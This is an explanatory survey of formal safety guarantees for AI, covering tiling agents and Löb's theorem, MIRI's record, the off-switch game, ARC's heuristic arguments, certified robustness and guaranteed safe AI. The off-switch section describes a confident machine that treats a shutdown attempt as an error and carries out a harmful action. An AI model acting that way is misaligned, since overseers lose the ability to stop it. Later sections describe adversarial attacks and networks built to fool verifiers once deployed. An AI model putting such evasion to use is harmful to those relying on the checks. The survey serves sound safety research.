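Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding the assumption that P is false gives a larger system, which can prove that T does not prove P. This is the same as proving that T and "P is false" do not contradict each other, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. T therefore rules out "P is false", and so T proves P.

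The parent can't check every action of a smarter successor in advance, because if it could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent.

Another approach is to give the parent a stronger system, which includes the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can only trust agents with a system weaker than T, so each generation's system is weaker than the last. An agent that starts with 100 such levels of trust runs out after 100 generations.

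*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggested letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason when an agent reasons about itself, and proposed two that avoid the problem.

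Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that many of these difficulties carry over to early logics that use probabilities. The obstacle therefore may not be just an artefact of modelling agents that act only on formal proofs, which real AI systems are unlikely to do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more hopeful. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

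### What MIRI promised and how it scored itself

In MIRI's technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted smarter-than-human AI to reliably pursue beneficial goals, even in situations its programmers had never envisioned. They considered extensive testing combined with a "gut-level intuition" not enough for this, and wanted a formal understanding of why the system should behave well.

They made modest promises about results and gave no probability of success. They compared their work to early computer chess, where Claude Shannon described an ideal player as searching a tree of moves. Nobody could build that player, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed. The agenda's aim was likewise to make safe systems easier to design later, whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred.

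MIRI did publish yearly forecasts, which is rare among guarantee agendas. It predicted how much progress it would make in each research area on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), then rated the outcome. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) give both sets of numbers:

| Research area | Predicted for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Rated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about logic, and learning by an agent inside its own world | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
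| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents, including tiling | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Tolerating human error | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Specifying values | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

The predictions add up to 36 and the ratings to 40, so by its own account MIRI was slightly too pessimistic overall. It did better than expected on reasoning about smarter agents and worse on tolerating human error. But MIRI graded its own work, and the scale measured only a year's progress, not how much work remained, so good scores did not show that MIRI would finish in time.

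### Logical induction

The high ratings for 2016 reflect a result that was actually achieved. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. For example, someone may know how to compute the billionth digit of pi without knowing what it is. In 2014, MIRI listed as an open problem how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that a reasoner could check by computation but hasn't.

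Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI solved a version of it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm works like a market in mathematical statements. Each statement pays a dollar if true, and its price is its probability, so a price of 10 cents means 10%. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no fast method predicts a digit of pi better than chance, the algorithm learns to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%.

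The theorem describes long-run behavior and gives no useful limit on how long good probabilities take to appear. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and MIRI's *2018 Update* acknowledged that machine learning researchers were not using it. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle. He called such progress "deconfusion".

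Logical induction did not settle the tiling problem either. The forum index *Tiling Agents* lists a June 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

### "Largely failed"

In the same 2018 update, MIRI described research it had begun in 2017 in the hope of finding a different foundation for AI, one as broadly useful as the trial-and-error training behind neural networks but much easier to understand and direct. Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AI with general human-level abilities. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". He also reported a solution to the original tiling problem, with a paper to follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

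From then on, MIRI kept most of its results private by default. It worried that publishing them might help others build dangerous AI, and thought its researchers would work faster without having to explain themselves. It acknowledged that the secrecy would make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) said that the 2017 project had "largely failed". Soares said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI said that some of the project's staff were leaving and that it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year.

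Soares's second reason was that the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. If that was the only problem, the project might have been a good bet with fifty more years, but extra time would not have saved it if the theory was wrong. Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, and some staff tried to rescue it. Because the research was private, nobody outside MIRI could check which explanation was right.

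The announcement was about the 2017 project and did not say that the older work on tiling and logic had failed. In a strategy update that January, MIRI (2024) said that its team for this research had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI had not tried to expand it.

By then, MIRI mainly argued that the field of AI alignment as a whole was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years away. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It noted that its staff disagreed about how much hope remained for technical work.

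In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that without a government effort to suspend frontier AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely". It continued to support some alignment research.

MIRI therefore lost confidence mostly in its ability to deliver results, not in the correctness of its theorems or the truth of their assumptions. Work on the mathematics of tiling continued slowly. Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI, and in March 2025 he published the sketch of tiling results with Hsia and Rapoport.

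### Russell's machine that lets people switch it off

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, focused on how people specify an AI system's objective. Standard AI systems pursue a fixed objective, so if people specify it wrongly, a capable system will pursue the wrong thing. Russell proposed that a machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences while being uncertain what they are. He called this goal "provably beneficial" AI.

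The mathematical setting is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both do well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn about them from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used a small game of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The machine is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

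Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +20 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −30. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or 5, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 20, or 14, so the machine does best by letting the person control the off switch.

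According to the theorem, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives if the person decides rationally, and strictly better if the machine also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The machine needs no separate rule to make it obey, because the person's decision gives it useful information.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose that whichever way the person should decide, they decide wrongly 10% of the time. They then block some good actions and allow some bad ones. With the same payoffs, the expected values are:

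| Machine's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.0 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| 99% | 19.5 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |

The more certain the machine is, the less reason it has to let anyone stop it. At 70% certainty, it should wait only if the person errs less than about 39% of the time, and at 99% that limit falls to about 1.5%.

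This may be fine if the machine is right. For example, a self-driving car should probably not let a small child switch it off on a motorway. But Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the machine may be confidently wrong because its programmers made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for an assistance game.) He constructed examples in which errors in the machine's description of possible human preferences remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

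The last row of the table shows this effect. Suppose the action is really worth −30, but the programmers left that possibility out. The machine is certain the action is worth +20, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as a human error and goes ahead with the harmful action. No evidence will correct it, because it gives the true value a probability of zero.

One reply is to give the machine a range of possible preferences so broad that it always includes the true ones. This would help in the example, but nobody knows how to write down a range that is certain to include everything people care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had shown that a machine that infers an imperfect person's preferences can do better than one that obeys every order, but that it does worse if its model leaves out things the person cares about. They studied how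 a machine might detect such a gap, and suggested that machines should err on the side of obedience.

Carey argued for systems that would obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module worked correctly, even if the programmers had made mistakes about human preferences. He acknowledged that simple ways of building such systems had their own difficulties. This approach would shrink the trusted base, much as seL4 let engineers protect a helicopter's flight controls without trusting its camera software.

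The off-switch theorem is correct and easy to check, but it is doubtful whether a real system would satisfy its assumptions. A modern language model has no explicit list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Russell later co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, an approach that relies on a separate verifier instead of the machine's own uncertainty.

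### From proof to heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on trained neural networks, whose inner workings nobody designed. A network may behave well for reasons that are too messy to prove in practice. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed looking for heuristic arguments, which give a reasoned estimate that later arguments can revise.

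They start by treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose a network does something dangerous only if two internal signals are both on, and each is on for 1 input in 1,000. The initial estimate of the chance that both are on is 1 in a million. If someone then notices that the signals respond to similar inputs, so that when one is on, the other is on half the time, the estimate rises to 1 in 2,000. A further argument might raise or lower it again.

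A proof that the dangerous behaviour happens at most once in a million inputs could never be overturned like this. ARC gives up that certainty in the hope that heuristic arguments might exist for large networks that nobody could prove anything useful about. It wants to use them to estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in testing, and to notice when a network produces a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. Christiano and his co-authors had no general method for producing the estimates and presented finding one as an open problem.

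The main danger is overlooking an argument. In the example, anyone who missed the connection would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 500. For the approach to work, it must be possible to find an explanation whenever a network has a property that would be very unlikely by chance.

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC turned this hope into a precise conjecture about random circuits. A reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 other bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs randomly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. A circuit where none do would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained it. Neyman conjectured that every circuit where none do has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program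 can check, and that the same program would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

ARC also tried its ideas on small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating how often these models produce a particular very rare output. Methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the output did better than methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activity, which are more like heuristic arguments. Both did better than sampling inputs at random.

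In a 2025 progress report about competing with sampling, Neyman wrote that ARC had made faster theoretical progress after settling on a more specific goal. ARC now wanted to estimate a network's average output by analysing its weights, the numbers set during training, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. This goal is much easier to check than the original one because researchers can test whether a method does at least as well as sampling on a given network.

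In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, to test how completely researchers can explain a network. One of them, with only 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC did not yet have a full explanation of how it works.

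## Certified robustness of neural networks, 2017 to 2026

ARC moved away from proof because it wanted to cover anything a large network might do. Certified robustness researchers kept using proofs, but for the much narrower claim that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. They report results on shared benchmarks, which makes their early and recent work easier to compare than that of most guarantee agendas.

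### Why tested defences kept failing

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accurate image classifiers misclassify altered images that people cannot tell from the originals. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, so tiny changes to many inputs can add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every number by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 0.06, because most of the changes cancel out. Choosing each direction to match the sign of the weight moves the score by about 3.1. Random testing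 would almost never find the second change, but an attacker who knows the weights can calculate it.

For several years, researchers proposed defences that withstood every known attack, and then other researchers broke them with new ones. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most attacks look for a harmful change to the input by following the slope of the network's score. Seven of the defences relied on making that slope useless, which stopped standard attacks but left the networks vulnerable to adapted ones.

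Other researchers then began to test new defences for five common signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence could pass the test and still be weak. A failed attack does not show that a defence would withstand other attacks.

### What the founding papers promised

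A certified defence comes with a proof, for a given input, that no change up to a stated size, called the certified radius, will alter the network's answer. Some researchers measure a change by the largest difference in any one pixel value, and others by the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all pixels. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a limit of 2/255 per pixel means two steps of brightness.

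In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted "formal guarantees" about networks in safety-critical systems. They checked 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons, about ten times as many as any previously verified network.

The team checked 42 networks and found that none of them ever outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved a second property for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on four others. A third property failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the specification had been too strict. The team also found an input where one network's output differed from the table it was meant to replace, and planned to retrain that network.

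Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) were more ambitious, asking in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its error on unaltered test images was 4.2%, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise it above 35%. They hoped, "optimistically", that better methods might lead to "finally closing the chapter on adversarial vulnerabilities in the visual domain".

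In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter wrote that one earlier defence had been effective "until it was not". They wanted to "truly harden classifiers" with guarantees that hold even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier, and described their networks as "by far the largest verified networks to date".

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) described certified defences as an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game". They were the most modest of the four groups about their own method, calling it "a promising direction for future research".

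None of these statements came with a date or a probability. All the guarantees applied only if the attacker stayed within the chosen measure of change. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that rounding errors in their software meant it "does not guarantee soundness".

### Following an interval through a network

Most neurons in these networks are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bound propagation avoids checking each combination by calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value.

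Take a network with one input x and two neurons. The first computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output y is their sum. If x can be anything from −1 to 1:

1. The first neuron's value is between 0 and 1.
2. The second neuron's value is also between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the two ranges gives a y between 0 and 2.

In fact y never exceeds 1, because the two neurons cannot both be on. The method does not account for their shared input. This kind of error never leads to a false certificate, but it leaves a true property such as "y stays below 1.5" unproved.

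The slack can grow quickly with depth. Suppose ten copies of the network are chained, with 2y − 1 from each copy as the input to the next. The true output of every copy stays between 0 and 1, but the computed upper limit doubles with each copy, from 2 after the first to 1,024 after the tenth.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y is again between 0 and 1. Together the two cases give the exact range. Each further split can double the work, but Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough.

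Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a sloping line instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives a limit on y of exactly 1. This is a simple convex relaxation, which replaces the network's true behaviour with a larger but simpler set of possibilities.

Relaxations also allow values that the network can't produce. At x = 0, both neurons output 0, but the lines allow each to be as high as 1/2. If a network computes y twice and subtracts one copy from the other, its output is always 0, but the relaxation allows anything from −1 to 1.

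In real networks this slack could make a certificate worthless. Raghunathan and colleagues compared their network with one that Wong and Kolter had trained using a different relaxation:

| Network | Error under a strong attack | Limit from the relaxation used in training | Limit from the other relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Wong and Kolter | 22% | 26% | 93% |

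Both networks withstood most attacks, but each relaxation gave a useful limit only for the network trained with it. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that arbitrary networks are hard to analyse and that researchers should train networks to be easy to verify, just as programmers can write programs with verification in mind. This narrowed the promise by excluding networks already in use. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without its new, tighter relaxation.

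### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues added random noise to an image many times, ran an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and took the most common answer. This method requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), with a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius of the guarantee.

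Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker then moves the image a distance d, measured by total change. The proof works out how far the share of "cat" answers could fall:

1. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier except p, so it has to consider the one for which this move does the most damage.
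2. That classifier answers "cat" in the places that the cloud is leaving. How much more likely a place was before the move than after it depends only on its position along the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore says "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.
3. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the reverse function. For the "cat" side to hold a share p of the copies, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image.
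4. After the move, the image is d closer to the boundary, and the share of "cat" answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. An attacker could reach this radius by changing roughly a hundred pixel values by 30 brightness steps each.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. This limits the radius even if every copy gives the same answer. A classifier with a true share p gives "cat" n times in a row with probability p^n. To be 99.9% confident, the researcher can only assume the value of p for which p^n is 0.001:

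| Noisy copies, all classified as "cat" | Safe lower limit for p | Certified radius if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Doubling the last radius would take more than 500 trillion copies. Adding more noise also increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right 67% of the time when the noise level σ was 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

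The method is much weaker against an attacker who changes every pixel a little. Cohen and colleagues proved that p alone cannot support any guarantee beyond R, because for every larger move there is some classifier with the same p whose smoothed answer changes. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so changing each of them by t moves the image by t times the square root of 150,528, or about 388t. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a change of about 0.003 to every number, less than one brightness step.

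Cohen and colleagues replied to a related worry, that a fixed radius means less for a larger image, by pointing out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise. For example, in an image four times as wide and four times as high, averaging over blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. This stops the per-pixel limit from shrinking as resolution grows, but does not raise it.

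### How much accuracy comes with a certificate

The usual measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and can certify at a given radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for bound propagation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories.

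A third method builds the network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, which means the whole network cannot either. The gap between the network's two highest scores then gives the certified radius without random sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design to 2 billion parameters and lists results from earlier networks of this kind, including one from 2021.

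| Benchmark and allowed change | Result | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | 65% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | 35.5% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 in total | 2021 network listed by Hu and colleagues | 61.4% | 74.6% |
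| CIFAR-10, 36/255 in total | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 in total | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 in total | Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The largest gain in the table is on CIFAR-10, for very small changes to the image. Under the limit of 36/255, an attacker can change one number in the image by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 numbers by one step each. Part of the gain came from extra training images generated by another AI system.

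On ImageNet, the 2026 network still certified fewer images than the 2019 smoothed classifier, but its guarantee is stronger in one respect because it does not depend on sampling. Smoothing has improved slowly. For a total change of 2.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of ImageNet images in 2019, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8%.

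Progress in certifying robustness to per-pixel changes has also slowed. The method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) beat the best earlier results by an average of 0.37 percentage points for standard ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

Methods that start from a pretrained network may do better. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a total change of 0.5, with 90.1% ordinary accuracy. But certified accuracy falls to 40.5% for a total change of 1.0.

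Certification usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and certifying a larger radius reduces it further. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1.0. The first classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the second 41.0%.

### What the verification competition reaches

Since 2020, research teams have entered their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

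The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers had produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The largest network had 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But only 18 problems used it, and in some of those the attacker could change only one pixel. More complex designs have to be much smaller. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as today's language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the models classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

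Even specially trained networks can be hard to check. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% of those from one network.

Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the worst verifier did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. To test for false proofs, they include some problems with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. They hope eventually to require a proof certificate with every claim that a property holds. Until then, anyone who relies on such a claim has to trust the whole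 verifier.

For language models, the competition's certified results are narrow. One set of problems uses two small classifiers, one to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other for medical questions. Its designers reworded a sentence in several ways that kept its meaning, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

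The theorem covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording could fall outside the box and get a different answer. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems, for example to screen what users write. None of the problems Ladner and colleagues describe is about the text a chatbot produces.

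### Proofs about real numbers, networks on real chips

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it has to round. With the usual 64-bit numbers, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting 10,000,000,000,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

Katz and colleagues had left the problem of floating-point error for future work. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that it was a problem in practice. For an ordinary trained network, they found inputs that contradicted the claims of a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

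A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it does so on an ordinary processor. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough. The deployed network may use different precision from the verifier or add numbers in a different order, and that order may even vary between runs. The researchers built networks that detected such differences and behaved differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

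How much rounding errors matter depends on who made the network. Honest developers can allow for small errors by certifying robustness to a slightly larger change than they need. This would not help against a network designed to exploit rounding, so a buyer should not rely on a certificate for a network from an untrusted source.

Rounding also creates problems for the competition's judges. The earlier rules allowed small violations of the limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must stay exactly within the input limits. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the software they use as a reference also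 rounds.

### Whether a certificate means security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that a certificate does not show that a system is secure, even if the proof is right and the arithmetic is exact. A certificate gives the distance from an input to the nearest one that would get a different answer. It does not show that the answer is right, so an image altered by an attacker can also have a certificate.

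Their example is a classifier that gives every image the same answer, with a share of 75%. With σ at 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every image at a radius of 0.34, although the classifier has learned nothing about the images.

They also objected that an attacker might rotate an image, which changes many pixels by a lot but leaves the picture easy to recognise. Certificates can help attackers rule out places to look for a harmful change, so Cullen and colleagues recommended showing certificates only to trusted people. And the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other protections, in which case certification would provide "more security theater than actual security".

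The objection that a certificate can cover a wrong answer is correct for a single certificate on a deployed system, where nobody knows the true label. It applies less to certified accuracy, which counts only test images that the classifier gets right. A certified accuracy of 66% means that at least 66% of the test images would still get the right answer under any attack within the limit. A user who gets a certificate for a new image knows that an attacker limited to less than the certified radius has not changed the answer, but does not know whether the answer is right.

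Cullen and colleagues considered two replies to their argument. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agreed, but thought users were likely to overestimate the protection. They gave no measurements of how users behave. The second is that certification is still basic research for specialists, who understand its limits. They answered that other people will come to rely on these systems, and that researchers should explain the limits before then.

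The dispute is therefore mostly about what the theorems are useful for. As with the Wi-Fi handshake, a correct proof about one kind of attack leaves users exposed to others. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would have to cover many more kinds of harm than a change in a classifier's label.

### From "closing the chapter" to "an open problem"

Raghunathan and colleagues became more careful within a year in how they described the promise of certified defences. In January 2018 they wrote of "finally closing the chapter", and by November they described such defences as "one promise of ending the arms race". *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) defines certified robustness as a proof of reliable outputs under "a certain threat model", so the definition includes the guarantee's limits.

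More recent authors are blunter. Szász and colleagues wrote that all the leading verifiers they knew of "fail to reach this goal", meaning the safety of deployed networks. Cullen and colleagues wanted researchers to present certificates as "constrained assurances" rather than "blanket protections". In the 2026 competition report, Ladner and colleagues wrote that neural network verification "remains an open problem, despite significant efforts over the last years". Kaulen wrote that better certified training is "of limited practical value" if nobody can check the resulting networks in reasonable time.

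Most of these later statements come from different people, so they are evidence of how the field now describes its work, not of the founders changing their minds. Some researchers remain optimistic. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that their kind of certification "can track modern scaling trends". The claim concerns growth in the size and accuracy of certified networks and no longer includes a promise to end the arms race.

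## Guaranteed safe AI: what was promised and what critics answered, 2022 to 2025

Certificates for image classifiers cover only what a network outputs. From 2022, a few researchers proposed proofs about how an AI system will affect the world, even if the system is more capable than people. In 2024, they named this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. Their stated confidence ranged from a 30% chance of success to a claim that nothing else could guarantee safety.

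### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published the first of these plans, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. He wanted an AI system that would help people "ethically end the acute risk period", the time during which someone might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. The plan would work roughly like this:

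1. AI services turn existing science into a formal world model, and people review every change, much as programmers review code.
2. Other AI services help people write down, in the language of the model, what they want to happen and what they want to avoid.
3. A powerful AI searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well in the model.
4. A verified checker establishes how likely the policy is to stay within the agreed limits.
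5. A bargaining procedure picks a policy, and representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy it for a limited period.

Where nobody knows an exact probability, the model would contain a range. If engineers know only that a pump fails on 1% to 5% of days, a proof would have to hold for every rate in that range. Dalrymple planned to do this with infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that combines ordinary probabilities with worst-case reasoning.

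He listed four things that had to be true for the plan to work, and said how he felt about each:

| Hypothesis | What has to be true | His confidence in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough for the job | Speculative, but "much more plausible" than extracting hidden knowledge from an ordinary AI |
| Deontic sufficiency | People can write down limits that make humanity's survival very likely if the system respects them | "Optimistic" |
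| Model-checking feasibility | With AI help, a checker can prove useful bounds on a policy, and soon enough for developers to adopt the method | "Could become feasible" |
| Time-bounded optimisation | Developers can train a capable AI to work to a deadline without locking in the future | "Pretty confident" |

Dalrymple called all four "quite plausible". He also thought that if any of them failed, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

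The post gave no overall probability, but Dalrymple gave one in the comments on his later post, *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023). A reader worried that some of the mathematics was unfinished and might not be ready in time. Dalrymple called this "basically correct" and said the architecture was a research agenda that nobody yet fully knew how to turn into a working system. He added, "Even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time," and said he would love humanity to have a plan with better odds.

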